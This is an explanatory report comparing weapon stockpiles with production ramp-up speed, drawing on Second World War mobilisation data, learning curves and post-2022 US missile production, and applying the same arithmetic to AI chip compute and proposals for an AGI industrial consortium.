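# How fast states can scale AI compute and advanced manufacturing, and whether stockpiles or production speed matter more

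## How do a reserve and a production rate work together?

In a war or a long rivalry, a state can use the goods it already has and the goods its industry can still make. Armies have long weighed one against the other, mostly for ammunition, because nobody wants to pay in peacetime for everything a war might use up, and factories need months or years to speed up once a war begins. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make, and governments have started to treat access to them as a matter of national strength. The same arithmetic determines whether a large stock or fast production serves a state better for missiles and for chips, but the answers can differ because the inputs are very different.

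### Stocks, rates and delays

A *stockpile* or *reserve* is a quantity of finished goods, parts or materials that someone holds unused for a later need. Most AI chips are not stockpiled, because their owners put them to work as soon as they can. All the AI chips already in use form an *installed base*, which serves as a stock even though nobody stored them. Unlike a missile, which is used up when fired, a chip can run around the clock for years and remain part of the stock.

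A *production rate* is the number of units that factories make per month or year. One plant can have several production rates. For example, *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) distinguishes between the most missiles a manufacturer could make with its present facilities and the number it could make on one eight-hour shift, five days a week. A *ramp* is an increase in the production rate. *Lead time* is the delay between ordering a product and receiving the first unit, or between ordering a factory and getting its first output. *Connecting the Kill Chain to the Supply Chain* (McGrath, Matlik and Pinon Fischer, 2026) gives a lead time of about two years for missiles such as the Patriot interceptor and the Tomahawk.

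A *bottleneck* is the input whose supply limits total output at a given moment. Libicki's *Industrial Strength Defense*, a late Cold War study from the US National Defense University, gives the example of a plant that could make 2,000 missile parts a day while a shortage of another part limits missile production to 1,500 a day. If the plant runs at full capacity, a quarter of its parts pile up.

A *surge* is a time-limited increase in production achieved without converting the civilian economy. Loidolt (2026), in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, argues for a definition like this because American regulations, strategies and service documents use the word in different ways. *Mobilisation* means redirecting civilian industry, labour and materials to a national purpose, though *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010), a US military doctrine publication, also uses the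 word for calling up reservists. Libicki estimates that a surge raises output roughly 50 to 200 percent above its peacetime level, while converting the civilian economy might multiply output roughly tenfold, but later.

### From chip to usable compute

Usable AI compute requires more than finished processors. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a *fab*, a factory that makes semiconductor chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs the fabs that make most leading AI processors. Memory manufacturers, chiefly in South Korea and the United States, supply *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. *Advanced packaging* joins processor and memory in one unit, and TSMC calls its main version CoWoS. Server makers mount these units on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling equipment. The servers then need a data centre with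 electricity. A data centre's *time to power* is the time from its approval to its first running chips. A shortage at any stage can hold up the rest, so processors without memory, or servers without a grid connection, add no usable compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count compute in *H100-equivalents*, units equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and describe its growth by its *doubling time*, the time the total takes to double.

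### The balance

Four quantities determine the size of a stock at any moment:

stock at time *t* = starting stock + all production − all use − all losses to age

or, in symbols, *S(t) = S(0) + P(t) − U(t) − L(t)*, where the last three terms run from the start up to time *t*. Losses to age include goods that fail or expire and, more loosely, goods that lose value because something better has come along. For missiles in a war, use is the large subtraction. For an installed base of chips, use subtracts practically nothing and ageing accounts for almost all of the loss.

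Most of a government's options change one term or another. *Joint Mobilization Planning* lists several, including releasing war reserves, speeding up repair depots, taking back equipment promised to foreign buyers, accelerating existing contracts and buying commercial substitutes. Building new production lines raises *P* too, but only after a delay, during which the stock has to cover the shortfall.

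In *The D to P Concept*, Scott (1970) turned this into a rule for sizing reserves. D-day is the day the war begins, and P-day is the day an item's production rate equals its rate of use in the war. Supplies on hand on D-day have to last until P-day. Scott, a US Army colonel who managed a rocket programme, saw two alternatives but liked neither. A country could build up enormous stocks and hope to win before they ran out, or it could produce at wartime rates in peacetime, which might bankrupt it.

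If use jumps to its wartime level at once and production rises towards it in a straight line, the total shortfall is half the initial gap between use and production, multiplied by the time until P-day. In Scott's illustration, use jumps to 30 items per period. If production had started at zero and taken 12 periods to catch up, the army would have needed 180 items in reserve. It would also have needed enough goods to fill the ships and depots along the route, because a supply line delivers at the full rate only while it is full.

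To decide how much to store, an army needs to know the state of its factories as well as how much it will fire. Scott wrote that the right reserve "depends almost exclusively on the status of the production base", and he distinguished four conditions. A hot line already produces at the wartime rate, so output matches use from the first day of war and the army needs only the goods in its supply line. A warm line runs at a low rate to keep staff, suppliers and tools available. A cold line is idle but intact, and Scott estimated its upkeep at 1 percent or less of its replacement cost. In the fourth condition, the factory does not exist yet or still makes something else, and the army needs the largest reserve.

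The triangle applies only if output never falls, but output can drop to zero overnight when a foreign supplier stops delivering. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) list integrated circuits since 1980 as vulnerable to such a cutoff, along with the Chilean nitrates that Germany needed for explosives and lost to the British blockade in the First World War. Such goods are essential, have few substitutes, and come from so few places that an adversary could plausibly interfere with the supply. The shortfall in this case is a rectangle, and Libicki's formula for the buffer is monthly use multiplied by the number of months it takes to find a replacement source. Such a buffer can be cheap. Libicki estimated that $15 million of foreign parts would protect the existing production schedules of American guided weapons, on which the Pentagon was spending about $5 billion a year.

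### A worked example

In this invented example, an army fires 200 missiles a month. Its factories make 50 a month when the war begins, and output rises linearly to 167 a month over 48 months. The army has a reserve of 2,000 missiles, none of which age. A ramp of several years is realistic. *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026), by the Washington think tank JINSA, estimates that building up four American missile arsenals to the required size would take roughly 3.5 to 6 years.

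At the start, the army fires 150 more missiles a month than it receives. That gap shrinks by about 2.4 missiles a month each month, so after *t* months the army has drawn 150*t* − 1.22*t*² missiles from its depots. The reserve of 2,000 runs out after about 15 months, compared with a little over 13 without the ramp. The programme eventually more than triples output, but it gains the army less than two months because the factories are making only 87 missiles a month by month 15.

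If the factories reach 167 in half the time, the reserve lasts 19 or 20 months. If the reserve is doubled instead and the factories stay on their original schedule, it lasts until about month 39.

| Starting reserve | Time to reach 167 missiles a month | Reserve runs out after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | no ramp, output stays at 50 | 13 months |
| 2,000 | 48 months | 15 months |
| 2,000 | 24 months | 19–20 months |
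| 2,000 | 12 months | 39 months |
| 4,000 | 48 months | 39 months |
| 4,000 | 24 months | 79 months |

The faster ramp helps little here because its output comes late. By month 15, halving the ramp time has produced only about 270 additional missiles, whereas the second reserve adds 2,000 on the first day. The second reserve also lasts into a period when the factories make well over 100 missiles a month. Stored missiles then have a smaller monthly shortfall to cover, so doubling the reserve makes it last more than twice as long. This effect is stronger in the last row of the table, where the combined gain from both improvements is much larger than the sum of their separate gains.

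But factories have to make the second 2,000 missiles before the war. At the peacetime rate of 50 a month, this takes 40 months, even if none are fired in the meantime. A reserve is unused earlier production, and a government that wants a larger one after the fighting has started depends on how fast its factories can produce.

The rate of fire is also less fixed than it looks in the example. Scott called expected consumption the key factor in the calculation and admitted that for new weapons it rested on "guesstimates". Commanders can also change the rate. Loidolt recounts that in 1952 the US Army ordered its units in Korea to ration ammunition because stocks were shrinking and new production had not yet arrived. In the example, cutting fire from 200 to 150 missiles a month stretches the original reserve from 15 months to almost 35, and with about 50 more missiles it would have lasted until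 production caught up. But Libicki notes that troops short of munitions have to hold fire until a target is closer or more certain, and may have to withdraw. The month in which a reserve "runs out" is therefore best read as a deadline for producing more or fighting differently.

### When speed wins

Whether faster production beats a larger reserve depends on how long the contest lasts, how long the lead time is, and how fast the stored good loses value.

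In a six-month war, the example army fires 1,200 missiles. Its reserve covers all of them, and the 48-month ramp adds only 44 missiles to what the factories would have made anyway. Scott accepted this point and recommended relying on stocks for wars that are sure to be short and intense. In longer wars, a very fast ramp can keep the army supplied for as long as a larger reserve would. Reaching 167 missiles a month within a year supplies the army until month 39, and so does doubling the reserve.

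Even so, none of the ramps in the table saves the army in an indefinite war, because output levels off at 167 missiles a month while the army uses 200, so P-day never comes. Even if output had jumped to 167 on the first day, 2,000 stored missiles would have run out after about five years. A faster ramp to the same final rate adds a fixed number of missiles (about 1,400 for halving the 48 months) however long the fighting goes on, but the gain from a higher final rate grows every month. If the factories climbed to 250 a month over the same 48 months, they would have made about 3,000 more missiles than under the original plan after five years and about 8,000 more after ten, while the second reserve would still add only 2,000.

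The reserve has to last until production catches up with use. On the slow climb to 250 missiles a month, that happens only in month 36, and covering the shortfall until then takes 2,700 missiles. A reserve of 2,000 runs out by month 18, and for the next year and a half the army can fire only what the factories deliver. If the factories reach 250 a month in 24 months, production catches up in month 18, when the army has used 1,350 missiles from its reserve and still has 650. With this faster ramp, the reserve is enough for a war of any length. Libicki found a similar temporary shortage in calculations for the US Navy. In a war against the Soviet Union, munitions would have been scarcest between months 3 and 18, after the initial stocks had run down and before the civilian economy had converted to war production.

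To estimate how much a government should pay for output that arrives late, Libicki started by discounting its value according to the chance that the war will still be going on. If a war has less than an even chance of lasting six months, a weapon that takes six months to reach the front is worth about half as much as one already there. Late deliveries can be worth more than this if they deter a second round of fighting, or less if the early battles have already settled the outcome.

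Production looked very favourable on cost. Libicki estimated that spending $550 million beforehand on test equipment, tooling and stocks of slow-to-make parts would let American industry triple its output of ten guided weapons within six months. Over 15 months this would yield $5.5 billion of additional weapons, so the investment would be worthwhile if a weapon delivered between months six and 15 had at least a tenth of the value of one on hand at the outset. For the Mk-46 torpedo, $6 million could buy either 40 torpedoes at once or the capacity to make 1,600 more in an emergency.

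Those ratios come from surveys of manufacturers and engineering estimates, and nobody had tested them in a war. They also assume undamaged factories, enough skilled workers and continued access to foreign parts. An earlier Joint Chiefs of Staff study, which called for smaller increases, found only $1.60 of extra weapons for each dollar. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about lead time. The Joint Chiefs' study assumed peacetime delays, so the only way to deliver sooner was to buy expensive components in advance. Libicki assumed that wartime factories would run day and night and set aside civilian orders, but still do nearly all of the usual product tests.

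There is some evidence that delays can shrink like this. One subcontractor faced a year's wait for metal forgings, offered cash and three years' worth of orders, and received the forgings in three weeks. A working line also holds half-finished goods that it can rush through. Libicki calculated that American missile plants held about three years of production in various stages. Even if deliveries rose over six months to triple their usual rate, the plants would need more than a year to ship all of it, and only then would they deliver the first new orders. The two-year lead time that McGrath and colleagues report is therefore a poor guide to how soon a busy line can deliver more. It may be too optimistic for an idle line, which has no half-finished goods.

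Lead time alone can also decide the outcome. If new orders add nothing for 24 months and the plant has no work in progress to accelerate, the example army needs 3,600 missiles to last until the first additional one arrives. With only 2,000 in its depots, it runs out before then, however fast production rises after month 24.

Stored missiles lose value as they age, even in peacetime. If each loses 2 percent of its value a month and war comes three years after the government has bought its doubled reserve of 4,000, the stock will be worth only about 1,930 new missiles without replacements. The whole benefit of doubling will be gone. Continuous production can sustain the stock's value only up to a limit, the production rate divided by the loss rate. At 50 missiles a month and a 2 percent loss, the stock's value tends towards that of 2,500 new missiles, whatever its starting size. Doubling the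 production rate doubles that limit, while a second one-off purchase doesn't change it.

Libicki was more concerned with obsolescence than with rust. A change in the enemy's technology or tactics can make a stored weapon less useful, and a factory can usually switch to a modified design faster than an army can recall and rework its old stock. But investment in a production line is useful only while the line stays open, and the weapons often outlast it. The ageing term may be small enough to ignore for a shell design that changes little over decades. It matters much more for a reserve of AI chips, because newer generations are faster and total output is growing, so the same chips become a smaller share of the world's computing power even if they all still work.

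## How quickly did countries expand production in the Second World War?

Between 1940 and 1944, the United States expanded its munitions production 28-fold. Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany each expanded theirs about as much as the army in the worked example, which slightly more than triples its missile output in four years. Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed economic planning at the US War Production Board, published these estimates in 1946. He valued all weapons at 1944 American prices so that he could combine tanks and aircraft in one total and compare countries. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints his figures.

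| Munitions output, $ billion | 1935–39 (yearly average) | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

The American multiple is large partly because US production started from a low base. In 1941 the United States still made fewer munitions than Britain, Germany or the Soviet Union, but in 1942 it made more than Germany and Japan combined. The Soviet figures are the least certain, since Moscow released few details for many years after the war. But in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945*, Harrison (1990) built a new index from counts of weapons and reached the same ranking, with Soviet output above Britain's and Germany's and far below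 America's.

### The American build-up, 1938 to 1944

Foreign orders started the expansion of American aircraft production. In 1938, Allied purchases of American aircraft were five times those of the US government, and the Allies also paid for some new engine factories. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study of the mobilisation from the Washington think tank CSBA, credits these orders with preparing the industry while American demand was still low. This first stage was slow. Manufacturers needed about two years to fill the orders, and had delivered only a fraction of the aircraft when Germany invaded France in May 1940.

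In 1939, about 80 percent of the machine tools in the US government's own arsenals were more than 18 years old. Congress had begun to pay for new equipment in 1938, along with "educational orders", small contracts that taught a company to make a particular weapon. Winchester later estimated that its educational order for the M1 rifle saved a year when it had to expand production.

Large-scale American funding came after the German offensive in the west. A $6 billion programme of June 1940 was meant to equip 1.2 million soldiers and build enough factories to equip four million. The entire American munitions industry could then make 12 tons of TNT a day, while a single wartime plant later averaged 125 tons a day at its peak. By the end of 1940, builders had started on 22 new munitions plants. The government financed them because private investors had little reason to pay for a factory that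 would lose its only customer when the war ended. It hired companies such as Quaker Oats and Procter and Gamble to run them, choosing firms for their management rather than their knowledge of explosives. Shell-filling plants took nine months to build on average.

During the war, the US government spent $12.7 billion on about 1,600 new factories. Total investment in extra capacity came to $25–27 billion, nearly three quarters of the value of all physical capital American manufacturers owned in 1939. To attract private money, Congress let companies write off war-related investments over five years instead of 16.

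In 1941 most of this spending had yet to produce weapons. Critics in Congress complained that the Army was building new plants before it had fully used the old ones. The complaint was reasonable, because construction competed with weapons production for the same steel and workers. The Army was giving up output in 1941 for a higher production rate in 1943. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the War Department had already completed 57 percent of its new plant construction.

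In February 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production. Car manufacturers went on to make almost 90 percent of the bombs that American aircraft dropped, and tens of thousands of their subcontractors became available to make metal parts. Converted factories were inefficient at first because workers were unfamiliar with the new products and the machines had been designed for other ones.

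By then materials had become the bottleneck. Before the war, planners had estimated that equipping an army of four million for two years would take 25,000 tons of copper. The real requirement was almost ten million tons. New munitions plants ran well below capacity because they had no copper, while the government kept signing contracts. Harrison notes that by mid-1942 war contracts exceeded the national product of 1941.

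The War Production Board, which Roosevelt set up in January 1942, first tried to manage the shortage of materials with priority ratings. A rating determines which orders a mill fills first, but it cannot help when the top-rated orders alone exceed the supply. Later that year the board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which centrally allocated quantities of steel, copper and aluminium so that total claims could not exceed the supply. The end of most plant construction that summer also helped by freeing materials for weapons.

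Production of most munitions peaked in late 1943 or 1944. At the start of 1944, about 70 percent of American manufacturing capacity was making military goods. *How We Built the Arsenal of Democracy* (Herman, 2025) gives totals of 324,000 aircraft and 88,410 tanks for 1940 to 1945. Aircraft output in 1944 alone was about twice the 50,000 that Roosevelt had called for in May 1940, a target many had thought impossible. Sixteen shipyards delivered 2,699 standardised cargo vessels, known as Liberty ships, over four years. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* puts the 1943 average at 3.4 ships a day, or roughly 1,240 in the year.

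The United States got through the early years with neither a large reserve nor a high production rate. In 1941 the Army had a total of 16,000 tons of bombs and 450 million rounds of small-arms ammunition, amounts it later used every two months in France alone. British and Soviet forces did most of the fighting in the meantime, and two oceans kept American factories out of the enemy's reach. Even so, shortages affected every area of supply in 1942. The Army sent its invasion force to North Africa with half its equipment, and a lack of landing craft determined the pace of whole campaigns in 1943 and 1944.

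Forecasts of what troops would use remained poor until the end of the war. The US Army cut production of heavy artillery shells after using fewer than expected in the early campaigns, then had to ration them in Europe in late 1944 while factories rebuilt the lost capacity. Overall, though, the country made far more ammunition than it needed. American industry produced 21 million tons, but only half went overseas, and troops fired less than a quarter of that half.

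### Soviet, German and British production

Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, compared the ramps by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to each country's output:

*y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))*

Output *y* rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off near a ceiling *k*. Time *t* is in years, and the size of *b* determines the steepness. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/|*b*| years. Harrison's estimates imply that this took 2.4 years in the United States (from mid-1941 to late 1943), 3.3 in the Soviet Union and 4.4 in Britain. German output stagnated in 1941 and then climbed gradually until mid-1944, so it did not follow an S-shape.

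The difference between the Soviet and German ramps is clearest in the yearly counts of weapons, which Harrison gives in thousands:

| Thousands of units | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| German tanks and self-propelled guns | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Soviet combat aircraft | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
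| German combat aircraft | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |

Soviet war production was within 5 percent of its peak by the end of 1942, 18 months before Germany's began to level off. That year Soviet factories delivered four times as many tanks as German factories and almost twice as many aircraft. Germany made slightly more combat aircraft than the Soviet Union by 1944, but the fighting on the eastern front had been most evenly balanced between autumn 1941 and summer 1943.

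This would have been hard to predict from the prewar economies. Germany and the Soviet Union had similar numbers of workers outside agriculture, but a Soviet industrial worker produced perhaps 40 percent as much as a German one (an older estimate is closer to 80 percent). Both governments had invested heavily in war industry. Germany then gained factories by conquest, while the Soviet Union lost them.

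Harrison rules out these and other explanations, leaving mass production. In January 1944, German industry was making 42 types of aircraft and 26 types of artillery, compared with 18 types of aircraft and five of artillery in the Soviet Union. German officers wanted specialised weapons and frequent improvements, while Soviet officers accepted fewer models and cruder finishes so that factories could produce more. Output per worker in German munitions plants fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, while output per hour in Soviet engineering rose by about 80 percent between 1940 and 1942.

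This argument works by elimination, so it could be wrong if it overlooks an alternative, and its counts of weapon types depend on what one counts as a type. It still fits the German record better than the older theory that Hitler planned for short wars and deliberately held production down. Harrison relies on the historian Richard Overy, who showed that Hitler had demanded a rapid increase in weapons production and provided large resources for it, but the weapons did not appear. If this is right, money and orders were not enough to raise production quickly.

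The Soviet expansion also put the rest of the economy under severe strain. By the end of 1941 the country had saved its arms factories by moving many of them east, but steel, coal, transport and food supplies were collapsing, and the government spent much of 1942 repairing the imbalance. Foreign supplies helped. In 1943 Soviet military spending equalled 76 percent of national income, of which domestic resources covered 58 percentage points and net imports the other 18.

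Britain began to rearm on a small scale in 1935. Its munitions output roughly tripled between 1940 and 1943 and then stopped growing. By then the war was absorbing 57 percent of national income, and labour and materials were short throughout the economy.

### How much do factories learn?

One advantage of making many copies of the same weapon is that each copy takes less work. The standard formula for this *learning curve* is

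*h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)*

where *h(n)* is the labour that goes into the *n*th unit. Whenever cumulative output doubles, labour per unit falls by the same share, 1 − 2^(−*b*).

Suppose that this share is 20 percent, which makes *b* about 0.32, and that the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours. The second then takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 10,800. The same workforce can now build about nine times as many aircraft a month as it could at the start. Progress then slows, and the plant has to build about 8,600 aircraft in total before the hours halve again.

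An industry that divides its orders among dozens of models therefore needs more labour per unit, because it builds fewer of each. One Soviet factory built 15,000 Il-2 attack aircraft, whereas most Soviet production runs averaged about 900. On a 20 percent learning curve, the 15,000th aircraft takes only about 40 percent of the labour of the 900th.

The formula describes a pattern but does not prove that experience caused it, because a yard that has built many ships has usually bought better equipment too. The Liberty ships were a favourite example of learning by doing until the economist Peter Thompson found records of investment and ship quality in the US National Archives. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, points out that yards built much of each ship away from the berth where they assembled and launched it. This let each berth turn out more ships but required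 cranes, workshops and space.

In a 1997 draft, Thompson linked the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to additional capital and to falling quality, which he measured by the risk that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. In the published 2001 article, he found that estimates of the learning rate changed noticeably once he included the capital data, and that the yards had achieved part of the measured productivity gain by letting quality fall.

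Naval Gazing attributes the fractures mainly to design flaws that let cracks spread across welded joints, along with poor welding, and reports that minor design changes largely solved the problem. So the loss of quality may have been an avoidable mistake rather than an inevitable result of building quickly. Either way, counting ships alone overstates how much the yards had learned.

Earlier researchers had concluded that shipyards quickly lost what they had learned, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimated much smaller losses, possibly zero. These were working yards in wartime, however, so the result is weak evidence of how much skill would be lost on a production line that had stood idle for ten years.

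Aircraft factories provide a better test of whether demand itself makes producers more efficient. Comparing output with productivity can mislead, because the government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) addresses this problem using monthly records from 61 plants that built 83 models, or 204 combinations of plant and model. It estimates demand for one plant's fighters, for example, from the number of fighters all the other plants were making. Military strategy largely decided whether the country needed more fighters or more bombers, so this number should be unrelated to how well any one plant was run.

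He found that 1 percent more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent, after adjusting for how intensively plants used their equipment. In slides from 2021 the estimate was 0.2 percent, so the figure depends on the method. If the larger estimate is right, a plant with twice the orders would become about 26 percent more productive but would still need about 60 percent more labour and capital.

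Productivity grew 60 to 100 percent more in plants already close to full capacity. These plants had the most to gain from new methods, and they were more likely to replace custom work with production lines and to subcontract jobs. Their managers also did more to reduce absenteeism and quitting. The 2024 journal version keeps this conclusion. The finding suggests that plants without spare capacity can still respond to new orders, although most of the extra output has to come from extra inputs.

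### What growth multipliers can show

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, collects cases in which a sudden rise in demand forced manufacturers to expand. Its annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The last column below converts the multiplier after the shock into a doubling time.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after |
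|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| World production of first-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

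The cases show that production of complex physical goods can double in less than a year and keep growing this quickly for several years if demand lasts. Denain and Rivière divide the second multiplier by the first and conclude that shocks accelerated growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. They use this range, which excludes synthetic rubber (4.65) and drones (about 1.2), to forecast robot production.

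These ratios depend heavily on the starting point. American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the "shock", from a tiny base, so the ratio for tanks looks modest even though tank production grew faster than fighter production. Rubber production started from almost nothing, and the new industry took four years to build even with abundant government money. The drone row covers the whole world, so it does not show the expansion in Ukraine, where small workshops led the growth to more than two million drones a year.

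An average multiplier also doesn't show when output rose, and the stock available in the decisive years depended on that timing. In Harrison's figures, Soviet tank output grew by an average factor of 1.8 a year between 1940 and 1944, and German output by 1.7. But most of the Soviet increase came in 1942, when output nearly quadrupled. Between 1941 and 1943, the Soviet Union built about 55,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, compared with Germany's 21,000.

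The Second World War rows also have a selection problem, because they cover only countries that expanded quickly and leave out Germany. A government trying to predict how fast it will expand production should also consider Germany in 1941, when Hitler demanded more weapons but output stayed flat. Denain and Rivière caution that such cases do not show which input would limit a new expansion.

### Can anyone do it again?

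Hacker concludes that the American mobilisation is "more useful as an aspiration than as a model" today. He points to circumstances that no longer hold, but some mattered more than others.

Idle labour probably mattered less than is often assumed. The Depression had left factories and workers unused, which made it easier to start building in 1940. But the economy was close to full employment by late 1941, as Ilzetzki notes. Munitions output more than quadrupled the following year, so most of the growth came after the slack had largely gone. It came from new plants, converted factories, longer hours, people entering the workforce and higher productivity.

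A large existing industry is harder to replace. In the late 1930s the United States made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods. Goldsmith found that each country's munitions output at full mobilisation was roughly proportional to its prewar industrial workforce multiplied by that workforce's productivity. In 2023 China produced more than 12 times as much steel as the United States. Steel is a crude measure of industrial strength, but by Goldsmith's reasoning China is now best placed to repeat the American performance.

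Weapons have also become more complicated. In the 1940s a tableware company could switch to making bomb casings, and engineers cut the labour needed to build a 20 mm anti-aircraft gun from 132 hours to 35. Modern guided weapons need specialised parts from suppliers in many countries, so Hacker recommends simpler designs, or new weapons with ease of manufacture as a requirement from the start.

A safe homeland was a great advantage. Hacker cites an estimate by the company Govini that 25 well-planned attacks could cripple much of America's capacity to make advanced weapons. But Soviet production grew fastest while an invader occupied much of the country's industrial territory. So factories can expand under attack if a country has somewhere to move them and is willing to accept terrible losses elsewhere. This is much more doubtful for an industry that depends on a few highly specialised plants.

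The best-supported lesson is that early preparation helps. Prewar American planners expected mobilisation to take 18 months, but production peaked more than three years after the programme of June 1940. Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* dates the start of the build-up to 1934, which would make it even longer. More than 90 percent of the Army's wartime ordnance contracts went to firms that officers had surveyed before the war, and officials estimated that production studies saved at least three months. In Britain, Lord Beaverbrook, minister of aircraft production from 1940, got the credit for the fighters that won the Battle of Britain, but Harrison suggests that the programmes, factories and designs he inherited may have mattered more.

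The Roosevelt administration could also wait until its factories were ready before sending large armies into battle, because Allied armies were already fighting. American forces today would probably fight from the first days of a major war, and would need stockpiles to last the years it took factories to expand production.

In Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium modeled partly on the War Production Board. It would prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Industry would lead the consortium and share the costs with the government. The consortium would coordinate power permits, grid connections and access to computing.

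Pham credits the board with much of the wartime surge, but the chronology does not support this well. The War Department had finished more than half of its new plant construction before the board existed, and Harrison describes the huge increase in production during America's first year in the war as almost entirely unregulated, with agencies competing for the same resources. The government's most important contribution was to finance factories early, when private companies would not. AI companies, by contrast, already have enormous private investment. By Pham's figures, OpenAI alone expected to spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029.

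Converting existing factories would also help less now than it did in the war. Car plants could make tanks and bombs, but leading chips need clean rooms and nanometre tolerances that ordinary factories lack. The wartime precedent applies better to inputs that many companies compete for, such as electricity. Pham reports waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in some places, and a public body might shorten them or decide which projects go first. That would resemble the Controlled Materials Plan, which kept manufacturers' claims on copper within the available supply but did not increase that supply.

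## Why did some weapons factories speed up after 2022 while others did not?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States tried to speed up production of several weapons, with very different results. Output of Patriot interceptors more than doubled within two years, but the first Stinger missiles ordered in May 2022 were not due until mid-2026. The Army's purchases before the war predict this difference better than new money does, since the Pentagon placed new orders for both weapons within months.

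Loidolt reached this conclusion by comparing Army records of purchases and production rates from 2002 to 2024 for four guided missiles. A Pentagon press release of September 2024 had presented large production increases alongside $5.3 billion of new investment, but it left out weapons whose output had stagnated, so it was poor evidence of what the investment had achieved. Loidolt instead chose missiles that the United States had sent to Ukraine before 2024 and that officials or manufacturers had said they wanted to make faster. The Army manages all four, so differences between the military services can't explain differences in their production.

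| Missile | Entered service | Purchases before the invasion | Production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger, shoulder-fired, against aircraft | 1981 | No US purchases for 18 years | Stalled |
| Javelin, shoulder-fired, against tanks | 1996 | Barely enough to keep the line open | Up 14 percent |
| GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket | 2005 | Over 26,000 by the US Army and foreign partners, 2017–21 | Up 40 percent |
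| PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor | 2015 | Over 1,000 by the US Army, 2015–21 | More than doubled |

Funding for Stinger missiles arrived on 1 May 2022, and within 20 days the Pentagon issued an *undefinitised* contract, which lets work begin before the two sides settle the price. But the production line was idle. It had started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders, and those customers had supplied many of the rare old parts themselves. Some parts of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign them. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. AVweb's *Seniors Guide New Missile Production For Ukraine* describes how the manufacturer, Raytheon, brought back former employees in their 70s to teach their successors.

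The Javelin production line was already running, but it was slow. By one estimate, the United States gave away about a third of its Javelin stock early in the war, equal to roughly five years of production. The manufacturer set out to double output and warned that this might take "a couple years". But the maximum production rate fell after the invasion. The company that supplied Javelin's rocket motors had problems with its own suppliers, and the missile plant lacked workers and test equipment.

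GMLRS and PAC-3 MSE benefited from earlier preparation. By 2021 the GMLRS programme had bought a lifetime supply of the custom chips in its guidance system, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was building up a second source of rocket motors. PAC-3 managers kept a schedule of redesigns to replace ageing parts in time. An expansion of the PAC-3 factory began in 2019 and finished in late 2022, when Ukraine urgently needed interceptors. Before the invasion, Lockheed Martin had planned to reach 500 missiles a year, and it got to 550 sooner than it had projected.

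### Annual, monthly and delivered rockets

GMLRS production in 2024 reached about 14,000 rockets a year, not 14,000 a month as Loidolt's article states. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), production rose from 833 to 1,167 rockets a month, or from about 10,000 to 14,000 a year. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit MYP-1, Multiyear Procurement Criteria* (2023), a budget document, gives a maximum rate of 14,004 a year. At 14,000 a month, Lockheed would have needed less than four months to match the 46,728 rockets that the Army had received in the programme's history up to January 2023.

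The annual figure is the factory's capacity, and deliveries have been lower. In March 2023 a Lockheed representative said the company was at its full capacity of 10,000 rockets a year. The Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR)* (2023) records deliveries of just over 6,850 in that fiscal year. Training rockets, which the Army orders separately, may account for some of the difference. But total deliveries were also about 6,000 rockets behind plan by the end of 2023, which the report attributes to problems with rocket motors.

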